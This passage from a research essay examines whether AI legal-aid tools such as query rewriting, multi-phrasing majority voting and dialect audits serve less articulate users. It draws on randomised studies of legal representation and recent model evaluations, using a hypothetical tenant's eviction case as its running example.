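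The results from the other cities suggest that the difficulty of the process matters as much as the difficulty of the law. The divorces in Philadelphia raised few legal questions, but Greiner and colleagues found that people faced waiting times, offices with limited hours, and paperwork that sometimes required a photocopier or a typewriter. The process may have been easier in the unemployment appeals. Greiner and Pattanayak suggest that the hearings may have been friendly to people without lawyers, the issues simple, or the people who contacted the bureau unusually capable.

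In the Manhattan trial, tenants assigned to a lawyer did far better than the others, even though the court sent all the cases to three judges chosen partly because they were willing to assist tenants without lawyers. The gap might have been wider with less helpful judges.

### What lawyers contribute besides argument

If lawyers helped mainly by putting a case into better words, a tool that writes well could replace much of their work. The Philadelphia figures in Harvard Law School's *Too Poor to Divorce* allow a rough check. In the group with help from a lawyer, 54.1% had a divorce case on record at the family court and 45.9% got divorced. In the other group, 13.9% had a case on record and 8.9% got divorced. Among people with a case on record, about 85% of the first group and 64% of the second got divorced.

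If the second group had started cases as often as the first but still finished only 64% of them, about 35% would have been divorced instead of 9%. By this calculation, getting a case started accounts for 26 of the 37 percentage points between the groups, and finishing it accounts for 11. The split is approximate, because the few who managed to file alone were probably more capable than the rest, but it suggests that most of the benefit came before anyone had to persuade a judge.

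In Manhattan, some of the benefit of having a lawyer may have come from tenants taking part in their cases. About 28% of tenants in the group without lawyers defaulted or failed to appear, compared with 16% in the group with lawyers.

A much larger body of research with weaker methods supports this picture. The sociologist Rebecca Sandefur combined 17 studies covering about 18,000 cases, according to the University of Illinois' *Attorneys in civil courts make bigger impact working the system* (2015). She found that lawyers' advantage came more from helping with fairly simple procedures and dealing with the people involved than from deep knowledge of the law, which explained little of it. Lawyers know which office to visit and when, and how to "phrase things in the magic words that law understands". Their presence also makes busy courts more likely to follow their own rules. Non-lawyers with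 specialist training got results much closer to those of lawyers than to those of people without help.

Most research compares people who found a lawyer with people who did not. Greiner and Pattanayak argue that such comparisons are untrustworthy, because lawyers choose promising cases and capable clients seek out lawyers. In their review, they accepted only two earlier studies of legal representation, both randomised. An analysis that combines such comparisons has the same problems, so the size of the advantage Sandefur found is less certain than its likely sources. Liu (2016), in *How Do Lawyers’ Expertise Matter in Ordinary Litigation?*, says her results don't mean that legal knowledge is useless, and calls for research into when it matters.

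In Tenant B's case, knowing the law is hard to separate from knowing the procedure. A non-lawyer who had handled a hundred evictions would ask about written notice out of habit, but couldn't explain the case law behind the rule.

### Help for everyone at once

Free lawyers in housing court also helped tenants when New York City offered them across the city, which a trial with a few hundred people could not have shown. The city gradually introduced the programme for tenants with incomes up to twice the federal poverty level. *The Effects of Legal Representation on Tenant Outcomes in Housing Court* used this gradual rollout and court data from 2016 to 2019 to measure the effects. Tenants who gained lawyers were less likely to lose possession in court, owed smaller sums and faced fewer eviction warrants, so the benefit in Manhattan was not limited to a small group of volunteers.

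However, landlords seem to have responded by raising rents. *Equilibrium Effects of Eviction Protections* (Collinson, Humphries and colleagues, 2024) found that advertised rents rose by $22 to $38 a month within two years. Tenants who never go to court pay that increase too. AI advice that made evictions slower or rarer could also raise rents, but a comparison of tenants with and without a chatbot would not show this.

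### AI tools for legal aid staff

Legal aid offices can also use AI to help their own staff, so each lawyer can serve more people. In *Generative AI and Legal Aid*, Chien and Kim (2025) gave 91 people access to paid AI tools for one to two months. According to Law360's *Gen AI Shows Promise — And Peril — For Pro Se Litigants*, the tools included ChatGPT-4, Claude 3 and CoCounsel, a product for lawyers. A randomly chosen subset also received "concierge support", which consisted of examples of how colleagues used the tools, office hours, and individual assistance.

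After the study, 90% of participants said they were more productive, but only a quarter reported a medium to high increase, according to Law360's *Study Sees Promise for Gen AI Tools in Closing Justice Gap*. Everyone in the study had the AI tools, and only the extra human support was randomly assigned. The 90% figure is therefore self-reported, with no comparison group that lacked the tools. The study did not follow clients, so it can't show whether more people got help or their cases went better.

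Staff have nonetheless adopted the technology quickly. LawSites' *Legal Aid Organizations Embrace AI at Twice the Rate of Other Lawyers* (2025) reports that 74% of legal aid organisations surveyed used AI, about twice the rate recently found across the legal profession. Everlaw, which sells software to lawyers, conducted the survey.

Saving staff time helps less articulate people only if the office spends that time on them. An hour saved on summarising documents could go to a longer first interview with Tenant B, where the letter would probably come up, or to a short interview with another client. Chien and Kim expect a larger increase in coverage from tools that lawyers design for the public to use directly, and they propose voluntary certification for such tools.

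### What to expect from the AI versions

A model that understands users despite bad spelling and poor organisation does what *Haines* requires of judges. Like the *Haines* rule, it will probably do little for people whose accounts leave out a necessary fact.

Chatbots that explain the law or draft documents resemble handbooks and forms. Levy's evidence suggests they should make little difference to who wins. The federal filings since 2023 fit that prediction, because they rose sharply without much change in how cases ended. The comparison somewhat understates what chatbots can do, since a thirty-page handbook doesn't answer questions about the reader's own case. In matters like the Philadelphia divorces, where the main difficulty was filing the papers, a tool that completed them correctly could make a large difference even with little legal knowledge.

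A model that asks questions before it answers does part of the work of an active judge or a Housing Specialist, but it lacks their powers. The specialists heard both sides and could investigate the facts, whereas a chatbot usually has only one person's account and can't press a landlord to settle.

The closest AI equivalent of full representation is an agent that gathers the facts, files the papers and tracks deadlines. It could spend far more than 12.4 hours on a case at little cost. But if lawyers help partly because their presence makes a court follow its own rules, an agent on the tenant's phone would not provide that part of the benefit. Agents might also add steps that delay a correct result the process would have reached anyway, as happened in the unemployment cases.

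The Manhattan results are a reason for caution about screening tools. If experienced legal aid staff could not tell from an interview which tenants needed a lawyer, a model that ranks written requests has even less information to use, and requests from less articulate people contain the least.

The trials also show little about whether articulate or less articulate people benefit more. To enter the Housing Court trial, tenants had to telephone a legal aid office, attend a meeting or clinic and agree to take part. People who cannot describe their problem, or who don't know that it is a legal one, are less likely to get that far. About one in seven of the tenants who did needed an interpreter, and many had a disability, but the main results are averages across all of them. Lawyers might have helped most when tenants struggled to explain themselves, or when tenants could give a clear account.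 A legal aid office that offers an AI tool by lottery could find out which group the tool helps more by recording, before the draw, how well each applicant explains the problem.

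## Rewriting the question before the model answers

In query normalization, a rewriter, usually another language model, turns the user's message into a standard version before the model answers it. The user may get a chance to correct that version first. Baek and colleagues suggest rewriting every request to a fixed level of articulation, though they leave this for future work.

Let r(x) be the rewritten version of a message x. If the two tenants gave the same facts and asked the same question in different styles, an ideal rewriter would turn both messages into the same text:

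r(x_A) = r(x_B)

The answering model could not then treat the tenants differently. But Tenant B's message doesn't mention the letter, and the rewrite r(x_B) depends only on that message. A rewriter that added "I told my landlord in writing" would be guessing, and a tenant who had never written to the landlord could repeat the invented claim in court papers.

### Tenant B's message in four versions

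The table shows what the answering model might receive under four kinds of normalization.

| Variant | Tenant B's message after rewriting |
|---|---|
| Correcting spelling | My landlord is evicting me because I didn't pay rent. The heat's been out for weeks. How long do I have before I have to leave? |
| Restating in neutral language | A landlord is evicting a tenant for unpaid rent. The heating has not worked for weeks. How long does the tenant have before leaving? |
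| Extracting facts into fields | Problem: eviction. Reason: unpaid rent. Repairs: no heating for weeks. Written notice to landlord: not stated. Question: time left before leaving. |
| Matching to a question bank | Can my landlord evict me if I stopped paying rent because of a repair problem? |

Spelling correction leaves differences in tone and order. Neutral restatement removes those too, much as a judge does when reading a confused filing generously, but it can easily add something the user didn't say. Tenant B mentions the unpaid rent and the broken heating but never says that one caused the other. A rewriter that joined them with "so" would be right about Tenant B, but it would misrepresent a tenant who sent the same message after simply running out of money.

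The fields make the missing letter visible only if their designer knew that written notice matters. The rewriter must also record "not stated" rather than "no", because "no" would wrongly indicate to the answering model that Tenant B has no defence.

A question bank replaces the user's question with one that somebody has already answered. *QBR* (Yuan, Kao and Wu, 2025) describes a system that does this for a public legal information website in Hong Kong. Its bank contains 38,571 questions about 1,359 web pages. Legal experts wrote 15,333 of the questions and GPT-3 wrote the rest. Each question points to the passage that answers it. The system converts the user's message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and finds the questions and answers with the most similar numbers. The user then reads a short list of questions and picks the closest.

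Yuan and colleagues tested the system on 1,000 queries. It ranked the right page first 54.0% of the time, compared with 45.0% for the same language model without the bank and 25.4% for a keyword search. Given the right page, it chose the right passage 83.7% of the time, compared with 50.0% without the bank. However, ChatGPT wrote the test queries, and the system had trained on other queries that ChatGPT wrote in the same way. Without that training, it chose the right passage 64.6% of the time, so the bank does help, but real users may benefit less than the 83.7% figure suggests.

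Small user studies suggest that the question bank can make up for a lack of legal vocabulary. Participants who had to advise a victim of domestic violence searched for "protection order" when the term they needed was "injunction order". Their keyword searches failed, but they found the information through the question bank.

Using a bank also avoids inventing evidence, because its answers describe the law in general. Reading that the defence requires written notice could remind Tenant B of the letter. But Tenant B might not reach that answer, because the closest match to a message ending in "how long do i have" may be a question about notice periods. Users can also struggle to recognise the right question. In one example, a man had shouted at the user for photographing a nightclub sign, and the matching question was about taking photos that "cause any person to be reasonably concerned for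 his or her safety".

### Correcting spelling and dialect

*Social Perceptions of English Spelling Variation on Twitter* (2025) asked several language models for the standard form of unconventional spellings, and most models got every one right. Models can still lose accuracy when a message contains typos, so correcting the typos first may help. A conventional spell checker is riskier for this than a language model, because it may reject specialist terms. *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level* (2025) gives the example of "agentic", a common word in discussions of AI that such checkers often flag. Correcting spelling also doesn't change a message's vocabulary or rhetorical qualities, which Zhou and colleagues found that models mirror in their replies.

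Rewriting a dialect question in standard English sometimes can't improve accuracy much. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) put test questions into several varieties of English by changing their grammar. For African American English, accuracy fell by at most 3.5 percentage points across three models and three tests, and in one case it rose slightly. Even a perfect translation back into standard English could therefore recover at most 3.5 points.

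In *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries*, Tang, Deas and colleagues (2026) tested how translating real health questions affects retrievers, the programs that find documents for a person or a language model to read. GPT-5 mini translated 647 questions with features of African American English into mainstream English. Six retrievers searched 112,165 doctors' replies for the one that originally answered each question. A retriever scores 1 if it ranks that reply first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on. The table shows how far the average score for the original questions fell below the average for mainstream English questions from other patients, and how much translation changed it.

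| Retriever | Original gap | Change after translation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-Nemotron-8B | 0.091 | +0.044 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.077 | −0.005 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 0.064 | 0.000 |
| Octen-Embedding-8B | 0.062 | −0.004 |
| BM25, a keyword search | 0.040 | +0.023 |
| BGE-large | 0.034 | +0.032 |

Translation clearly helped three of the retrievers and made no detectable difference to the other three. Poor translations may explain the remaining gaps, since Tang and colleagues cite earlier evidence that models struggle to interpret and rewrite this dialect. Dialect may also not account for all of the gaps, because the two groups of patients asked about different problems, and one set of problems may have been harder to match.

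A rewriter can also change the meaning of a dialect speaker's question. In African American English, "the heat be going off" means the heat goes off regularly. If the rewriter changes this to "the heat is going off", it describes a recurring fault as a single event, which could weaken a tenant's case.

### Restating complaints in one style

In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) tested neutral restatement on a screening task. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini first rewrote real complaints about American financial firms in 36 styles, meant to suggest writers of different ages, places, education levels and social status. Models, including these two, then read the complaints and chose between no action (0), a remedy other than money (1) and money (2). They made slightly more generous decisions when the style suggested an older, college-educated or higher-status writer.

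For 500 complaints, GPT-4o-mini then rewrote all 36 versions in one plain, polite, chronological style before deciding. The average advantage of college-educated over high-school styles fell 94%, from 0.031 to 0.002 on the three-step scale, and that of high-status over low-status styles fell 87%, from 0.024 to 0.003. The decisions still responded just as strongly to facts, such as a documented error by the bank.

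The effect on who received money was smaller and less certain. The education gap fell by 78%, from 0.63 to 0.14 percentage points, and the status gap fell by about half, from 0.80 to 0.42. All these gaps were small to begin with.

The same rewrites reversed two gaps in Jev, a different system that assigns a probability to each remedy. The advantage for college-educated styles changed from 0.008 to −0.007, and the advantage for older writers changed from 0.015 to −0.012. A rewriter that makes one model fairer may therefore not do the same for another.

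Restatement also did not make decisions on individual complaints noticeably more consistent. For GPT-4o-mini, the average difference between decisions on two versions of the same complaint was 0.147 before rewriting and 0.138 after it, a change that could be due to chance. Rewriting did not turn the 36 versions of a complaint into one identical text, so the ideal r(x_A) = r(x_B) did not hold. The intended writer explained 72% of the variation in vocabulary among versions of the same complaint before rewriting and 32% afterwards.

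Two other models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.2, checked a sample of the restated complaints for changes to important facts. At least one of them flagged 6.5% of the texts, but both flagged only 0.2%. The difference matters for whether restatement is worth doing. Let g be the gain in answer quality when the rewrite is faithful, L the loss when it changes an important fact, and e how often that happens:

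Net gain = (1 − e)g − eL

Suppose an accurate rewrite improves the answer by g = 0.04 and a rewrite with an error worsens it by L = 0.5. These values are invented. If the error rate e is 0.2%, the net gain is about 0.039. If e is 6.5%, it is only 0.005. A small average improvement can easily disappear if the rewriter occasionally gets a date or an amount wrong.

### Rewriting ordinary requests and leading questions

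A model has to guess more when it rewrites messages from ordinary chats than when it rewrites a complaint. In *Conversational User-AI Intervention*, Sarkar, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues (2025) took real conversations in which a user seemed dissatisfied with a reply and had a model rewrite the message that prompted that reply. When GPT-4o both rewrote the messages and answered them, it judged the new reply better than the original in about 80% of cases and worse in 19%. These figures probably overstate the benefit of rewriting, because the original replies had already disappointed users and the study did not include GPT-4o's replies to the unaltered messages for comparison. When the much smaller Llama 3 8B did both jobs, its replies were better only 36% of the time.

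The researchers also read 100 of the rewrites. Only five clearly lost the user's intent, but 74 contained assumptions, and they rated about a third of those as less than very plausible. In one case, the rewriter assumed the user had Excel 2016. Assuming that a tenant gave written notice would be the same kind of error, with worse consequences. Sarkar and colleagues had the rewriter list its assumptions, which a decision aid could show to the user. They conclude that early in a conversation, when there is little context, a model should ask the user instead of guessing.

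*MIRA* (2026) tested five models with 4,320 prompts that worded the same clinical questions differently. Replies to prompts that suggested low health literacy were not factually wrong, but they tended to include less of the information a patient needs to make a decision. Adjusting the user's prompt did not reliably fix this.

Rewriting has worked better against sycophancy. Dubois and colleagues, who found that models agree more with assertions than with questions, also tried turning each assertion into a question before the model answered. They compared the results on a statistical scale where lower numbers mean less sycophancy:

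- With no remedy, replies to assertions scored 1.13.
- Telling the model not to be sycophantic lowered this to 0.51.
- Having the model restate the assertion as a question and then answer it lowered it to 0.16.
- Having a separate model write the question, and passing on only that question, lowered it to −0.55.

The separate rewriter may have worked best because the answering model never saw the user's opinion. In a decision aid, showing the model the original message alongside the rewrite would protect against lost facts, but it would also bring back the cues the rewrite was meant to remove.

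The experiment used debatable topics, and the researchers did not test whether the replies stayed factually accurate. They also warn that reframing could subtly change what the user is asking for. If Tenant B wrote "I'm sure I have no defence", the method would turn it into the useful question "Is there no defence?". But it leaves questions as they are, so it would not change "how long do i have". A method that also rewrote questions could replace this with "What defences do I have?", which would help Tenant B but not a tenant who has found a new home and only needs the date. Answering both questions would help both tenants.

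### What a tidy version can hide

Rewriting a question in neutral language can remove information along with style. "I think I told him about the heat" is weaker evidence than "I told the landlord about the heat", so a rewriter that removes the hesitation changes the testimony. Rewriting can also remove urgency. Priest's restated complaints were, by design, less emotional than the originals, but a legal aid office may need to notice that a tenant is frightened.

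A medical study suggests that such changes can affect the people who read a rewritten case. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025) compared the decisions of 36 medical students with those of four models, including GPT-4. For some cases, the researchers changed the patient's gender or made the language hesitant or colourful. For others, they had one AI agent interview another that played the patient, then had GPT-4 summarise the answers.

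Changes in gender and style affected the models' decisions more than the students', but the model-written summaries affected the students' decisions more. Students who read the summaries recommended managing at home over 30% more often than students who read the original cases, and recommended tests and other resources about 20% less often. The models' average recommendations hardly changed, so a developer who tested the summaries only on other models could have missed the problem.

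Gourabathina and colleagues suggest that the summaries may have left out or played down symptoms. Some of that information could have been lost in the interview, since the patient agent answered only what the doctor agent asked. The study can't show that the students' decisions got worse, because it had no agreed correct answers. It also tested style and summaries on different cases, so it doesn't cleanly compare the two effects. Even so, an office that gives its staff summaries of people's requests should check that they don't make serious problems look minor.

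### Asking the user to confirm

A confirmation step could catch some of these errors before they do harm. *In With the Old* (Lauritsen and Westermann, 2025) describes a hypothetical one for an online form that people in Washington State use to seek a court order against domestic violence. The form includes a large empty box for describing what happened. A chatbot would ask the user questions, draft the account and show it to them with the question "Does this seem accurate and complete?" If the user changed anything, the chatbot would check the draft again. In a variation, a legal aid lawyer would go over the draft with the user.

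This is a thought experiment, but Lauritsen and Westermann also tested part of the process. They gave 15 flawed texts to GPT-4o, with instructions about what each document needed, and had it ask for the missing information and write a corrected version. In the five texts that reported an apartment problem to a landlord, GPT-4o asked about every missing element. It sometimes also asked how the tenant had contacted the landlord, which the instructions did not require. That question could have led Tenant B to mention the letter.

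None of the corrected texts contained an entirely new fact, by the researchers' fairly generous standard. But when one text mentioned only that a leak had ruined the writer's computer, GPT-4o called the computer "an essential item for both my personal and professional activities". A tenant who signed that version might have to explain in court what professional activities they meant. The researchers wrote both the flawed texts and the answers to GPT-4o's questions, so the test does not show whether a lay person would have noticed the embellishment.

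Confirming that an account is "accurate" is also very different from confirming that it is "complete". Tenant B can check whether the heating has been out for weeks, but can't tell that the account is incomplete without knowing that written notice matters.

People who struggle to write a clear account may also struggle to check a formal one, because checking takes reading skill. They may assume that polished text is correct, or no longer recognise it as their own story. Suppose the rewriter changes an important fact in 6% of messages. If articulate users catch five out of six of these errors and less articulate users catch two out of six, the confirmation step lowers the share of messages with such an error to 1% for the first group and 4% for the second.

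A better design would ask about one fact at a time, in the user's own words where possible, and read the text aloud on request. "You didn't say whether you told your landlord in writing" is easier to respond to than a page of formal prose. Researchers could test any design by planting a false detail, such as a wrong date, in each rewrite and recording how often people with different levels of literacy correct it.

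## Asking the same question in several wordings

Query normalization relies on a single rewrite, so one mistake in it can spoil the answer. A multi-phrasing check puts the question to the model in several wordings and compares the answers:

1. Generate k wordings of the user's message, usually with a language model, and discard any that change its meaning.
2. Have the model answer each wording in a separate conversation, so that no answer influences another.
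3. Reduce each answer to a short decision, such as "has a defence", "has no defence" or "depends on a missing fact".
4. Measure how often the decisions differ.
5. If they differ little, return the majority answer. If they differ more, warn the user or pass the case to a person.

The disagreement rate is the share of pairs of answers that differ. Five answers make ten pairs. If four answers say Tenant B has a defence and one says otherwise, the fifth differs from each of the other four, so the rate is 4/10 = 0.4. A split of three to two gives 6/10 = 0.6.

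A model can give different answers even when the wording stays the same. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 on 500 questions drawn from real court cases. Each model sometimes named a different winner when given exactly the same text again, even at the setting meant to remove randomness. A check should therefore also repeat one wording several times and subtract the disagreement among those answers from the total, as the study of patients' messages did.

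In legal advice, it is difficult to reduce a long reply to a short decision. *PSF-Med* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) tested models on yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays and had to exclude between 3.2% and 8.7% of the replies, often because of hedges like "possibly". A legal decision aid can't discard such replies. One of the best answers to Tenant B's message is "You have a defence if you wrote to your landlord first", so conditional answers need their own category.

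### When a majority vote helps

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and each of five wordings independently gets the right one with probability 0.6. The majority is right if at least three of the five are right:

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.68

The 10 and the 5 count the ways of choosing which three or which four answers are right. If each wording is right with probability 0.4, the same calculation gives a 0.32 probability that the majority is right. Voting therefore raises accuracy where the model is usually right and lowers it where the model is usually wrong. By the same reasoning, Condorcet's jury theorem holds that the probability of a correct majority among independent voters approaches 1 as their number grows, provided each is right more than half the time. *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (2020) sets out the proof.

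The table shows how often each split occurs among the five answers, and how often the majority is then right.

| Split | Disagreement rate | How often it occurs | Majority right, if each wording is right 60% of the time | Majority right, if each is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 0 | 8.8% | 88% | 12% |
| 4–1 | 0.4 | 33.6% | 77% | 23% |
| 3–2 | 0.6 | 57.6% | 60% | 40% |

Each split is equally common in both cases, so a developer who saw only the disagreement rates could not tell whether a unanimous answer was probably right or probably wrong. To find out, the developer would have to test the model on similar questions with known answers.

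Most sets of questions contain some that a model usually gets right and some that it usually gets wrong. Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024) showed in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?* that, with such a mix, adding votes can first raise accuracy and then lower it. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on half the questions and 40% of the time on the rest. Its overall accuracy is 65.0% with one answer, 66.2% with a vote of three and 65.4% with a vote of five, and it falls towards 50% as the number of votes grows.

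Faghih and colleagues reworded factual and mathematical questions for 13 models, and their results fit this arithmetic. On school maths problems, every model was right more than half the time, and voting was 2 to 5 points more accurate than the average wording. On a set of hard factual questions, every model was usually wrong, and voting made 11 of the 13 slightly less accurate. The second result slightly understates voting's accuracy, because the researchers counted all wrong answers as if they were the same, whereas in a real vote they could split.

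Voting did less well when compared with the original wording of each question, beating it in only 8 of the 52 combinations of model and test. It seems to help more with an unlucky wording than with a clear one. That would favour less articulate users if their wordings are more often unlucky, but the experiment used rewordings by GPT-4.1-mini, not messages from people.

An aid that advises people can sometimes use an answer that appears in only a minority of replies. If each of five wordings independently has a 40% chance of leading the model to mention the defence based on the broken heating, there is a 92% chance that at least one reply will mention it (1 − 0.6⁵). The aid could list every defence that came up and mark the rare ones as uncertain. Some of the extra defences would be wrong, but missing a real defence usually harms a tenant more than seeing a wrong one.

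### Why five wordings count for fewer than five votes

The calculations above assume independent answers, but all five come from the same model. If it has learned the wrong state's rule on withholding rent, it will probably apply that rule in every wording. Suppose that the five answers are always identical on half of all questions and vary independently on the other half. If each answer is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 64% of the time instead of 68%, which halves the benefit of voting.

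*Odds Law* (2026) gives a formula for how many independent votes a set of n correlated votes is worth, where γ is the correlation between any two of them:

n / (1 + (n − 1)γ)

With γ = 0.5, five votes are worth about 1.7 independent ones, and adding more votes can never raise that above two. The formula fits the results of *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), which tested a panel of nine different models. Their average correlation was 0.39, which makes nine votes worth about 2.2 independent ones. The majority was right 72% of the time, compared with the roughly 94% expected of independent judges.

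Legal questions show the same problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when several models got a multiple-choice question wrong, 87% of them on average picked the same wrong option. A vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, less often than the best single model (90.5%). Yet at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

Asking the same model again may add very little. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (Bang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested how well current models estimate the public's answers to survey questions. It measured a model's accuracy by the number of randomly chosen people a survey would need to match it. Averaging two runs of the same model raised that number by only 1% to 3%, and adding a second model to a stronger one typically raised it by 2.7%. Rewording the request changed a model's accuracy only slightly. Estimating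 a percentage differs from deciding whether a tenant has a defence, but the result suggests that five matching answers should not be treated as five separate opinions.

### Disagreement as a sign of error

Disagreement could still be a useful warning, even if voting barely improves the answer. In *Mapping from Meaning*, Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected six answers from GPT-3.5 to each of 1,000 trivia questions, either by asking one wording six times or six wordings once each. They measured how widely the answers varied in meaning, a finer measure than the disagreement rate.

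The researchers scored the warning by the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer comes with more variation than a randomly chosen right one, so a score of 50% would make it useless. Repeating one wording scored 79.0% and using six wordings scored 84.9%, with no loss of accuracy. On a second set of questions, the score rose only from 66.8% to 69.6%. Rewording also helped the chat version of Llama 2 but made little difference to the version trained only to predict text. All these models are several generations old.

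Agreement between answers is weak evidence that they are right. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers from models that attempted each of a set of hard science and maths problems 50 times. On the science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and in 48% of those cases the answer was wrong. Newer models are more accurate, so their consistent answers should be wrong less often. But Ding found that GPT-4.1 was more consistent than the smaller GPT-4.1 mini without being more accurate, so a more consistent model isn't necessarily more reliable.

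Different current models also tend to make the same mistakes, so a second company's model is a poor check on the first. Of the 16 models that Bang and colleagues tested, the two best were Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra. When the best model's estimate was off by more than five percentage points, the second-best model's was off in the same direction 93% of the time.

A model may also become overconfident when it rewords a question itself and reads the rewordings before answering. Faghih and colleagues found that this method raised the share of correct answers for six of seven models, but for five of them it raised the share of wrong answers by more. GPT-3.5's correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, while its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%, because it declined to answer far less often. A decision aid should therefore keep the wordings in separate conversations.

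### What the check costs

A check with five wordings takes about seven model calls instead of one: one to write the wordings, five to answer them and one to compare the answers. The model can answer all five wordings at the same time, but this reduces the user's wait more than it reduces the computing. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026), a study of models that control robots, found that processing four wordings together took 2.98 times as much computing as processing one.

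Repeating one wording would probably help less than using the same amount of computing to ask in several wordings. *RE-PRESENT* (2026) made a similar comparison with groups of small models answering multiple-choice questions, but it varied the choice and order of the options, not the wording of the question. Varying the options raised accuracy by 1.14 points for the smaller models and 0.76 for the larger ones, while an extra run with the options unchanged raised it by 0.37 and 0.26.

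When someone might lose their home, a few extra model calls cost little, though staff time is likely to cost more. In Faghih and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4.1's answers received different grades across wordings on 15% of the maths problems and 30% of the hard factual questions. If a legal aid office saw similar rates and had staff review every such case, they would review 150 to 300 of every 1,000 messages. Reviewing only the cases where the answers disagree most would reduce that number but let more errors through.

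### Agreement about an incomplete question

Tenant B's message doesn't mention the letter to the landlord, so faithful rewordings won't either. Faithful rewordings of "how long do i have" are also still requests for a date. The model could answer all five by explaining how long an eviction takes, and the disagreement rate would be zero. Tenant B would be no better informed, and a note that "five out of five checks agreed" might make the advice look safer than it is.

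A model can also give stable answers because it ignores relevant information it was given. Sadanandan and Behzadan replaced the X-rays in their questions with blank grey images. MedGemma 27B, a medical model, gave the same answer without the X-ray 85.0% of the time, compared with 66.4% for the smaller MedGemma 4B. The larger model had looked more reliable because rewording changed its answers to only 9.4% of questions, compared with 18.2% for the smaller one. Some of that consistency probably came from guessing from the question alone.

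### Wordings that a model writes

Models that simulate users tend to write more fully and politely than real people do. *AutoSim* (2026) found that a model's search requests averaged 37.5 words, compared with 12.8 for real users. Even when the model was asked to be terse or shown real examples, its requests could still be told apart from real ones. In customer service conversations, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) classed 29% of people's messages as short but only 1% of GPT-4o's. A check that uses model-written wordings could show that an aid handles five versions of Tenant A's style without testing Tenant B's.

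Filtering out unfaithful rewordings can make this worse. For *FHIRPath-QA* (2026), a set of questions about medical records, GPT-4o wrote equal numbers of rewordings in the style of clinicians and of patients. A filter then removed those that differed too much from the original. The researchers set a looser limit for the patient versions but kept only 856 of them, compared with 1,239 clinician versions. Such a filter is more likely to reject a wording the more it resembles how a lay person would ask the question.

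Models also have more trouble with rewordings written by people than with those written by models. *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?* (Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger, 2024) compares 7,782 human rewordings of reasoning problems with model-written ones. The human versions varied more in vocabulary and grammar, and the model tested was less consistent on them in three of the four sets of problems. That model was older and much smaller than today's chatbots, but the comparison suggests that checks with model-written rewordings underestimate how much answers vary.

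The type of rewording matters too. In the X-ray study, replacing a word with a synonym changed 6 to 8% of answers, while changing "Is there X?" to something like "Can X be identified?" changed 25 to 35%. A check that only swaps synonyms will miss much of the instability. Including the user's original message among the five wordings at least ensures the check includes the way that person writes.

Polished rewordings could still narrow the gap between users who give the same facts and ask the same question, as query normalization is meant to do, even if voting did not make the answers more accurate. None of these experiments tested this with real users.

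### An audit by wording and user group

An audit before release can show whether some groups get worse advice, because it can use messages from many people and cases with known answers. A check done while answering has only one person's message and no known answer to compare against.

*A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke, 2025) describes a small audit of Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, using 720 versions of typical shopping questions in six varieties of English. Rufus gave wrong answers to 6% of product questions like "Is this jacket machine washable?" When the question left out "is", as African American English and Singaporean English allow, it failed 69% of the time, usually by searching for other products. An average score would have hidden this fault, which Amazon could fix by training Rufus on that grammatical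 pattern.

A rule-based program produced those versions, so Harvey and colleagues describe the result as evidence of bias against text in a dialect, not against the people who speak it. They consider messages from real speakers the gold standard and warn against using language models to imitate dialects, because models exaggerate the dialects' features.

An audit of a legal decision aid could work as follows:

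1. **Match the facts.** Lawyers prepare a set of cases and list what a good answer to each must contain, such as a defence and a deadline. Each case has a twin in which one decisive fact is different, for example a tenant who never wrote to the landlord.
2. **Collect real wordings.** People with different levels of education and different first languages learn the facts from letters, photographs and recorded calls, then write to the aid in their own words. Because ways of asking vary largely independently of topic, every group should cover every case.
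3. **Run the aid as the public will use it.** The researchers send each message several times to measure random variation, and record both the first reply and the advice at the end of the conversation.
4. **Grade without knowing the author.** Graders see the full facts and the aid's advice, but not the user's messages or group.
5. **Report results by group.** The report gives each group's average quality, its disagreement rate on each case, and how often the aid missed a defence or deadline. It also covers combinations, such as people with little schooling who speak English as a second language.

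The articulation gap, defined earlier, is the difference in average answer quality between two groups. An aid can be consistent across wordings simply by ignoring the decisive fact. The twin cases reveal this, because such an aid gives both twins the same advice even when users mention that fact.

To find the cause of a gap, the researchers could add any missing facts to each message in a plain sentence and run it again. Suppose the aid mentions the right defence to 86% of group A and 70% of group B with their original messages, and to 90% and 87% with the missing facts added. The gap falls from 16 points to 3, so missing facts account for 13 points, and style and framing account for the other 3.

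Such an audit needs many writers. If each person writes one message, researchers need about 290 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 80% and 70% at the usual 5% significance level. To detect a difference between 80% and 75%, they need about 1,100 in each group. Sending the same message a hundred times doesn't reduce these numbers, because it adds no new writers.

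The developer can reuse the messages whenever the model changes, so most of the expense is one-time. An outside auditor should keep some of the messages private, because a developer who has seen them all could train the aid to handle those without improving its answers to people who write differently.

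## Having the model ask clarifying questions

Tenant B never mentions the letter to the landlord, so neither a better rewrite nor five more wordings can reveal it. But Tenant B knows about the letter, so a model could learn about it by asking a clarifying question.

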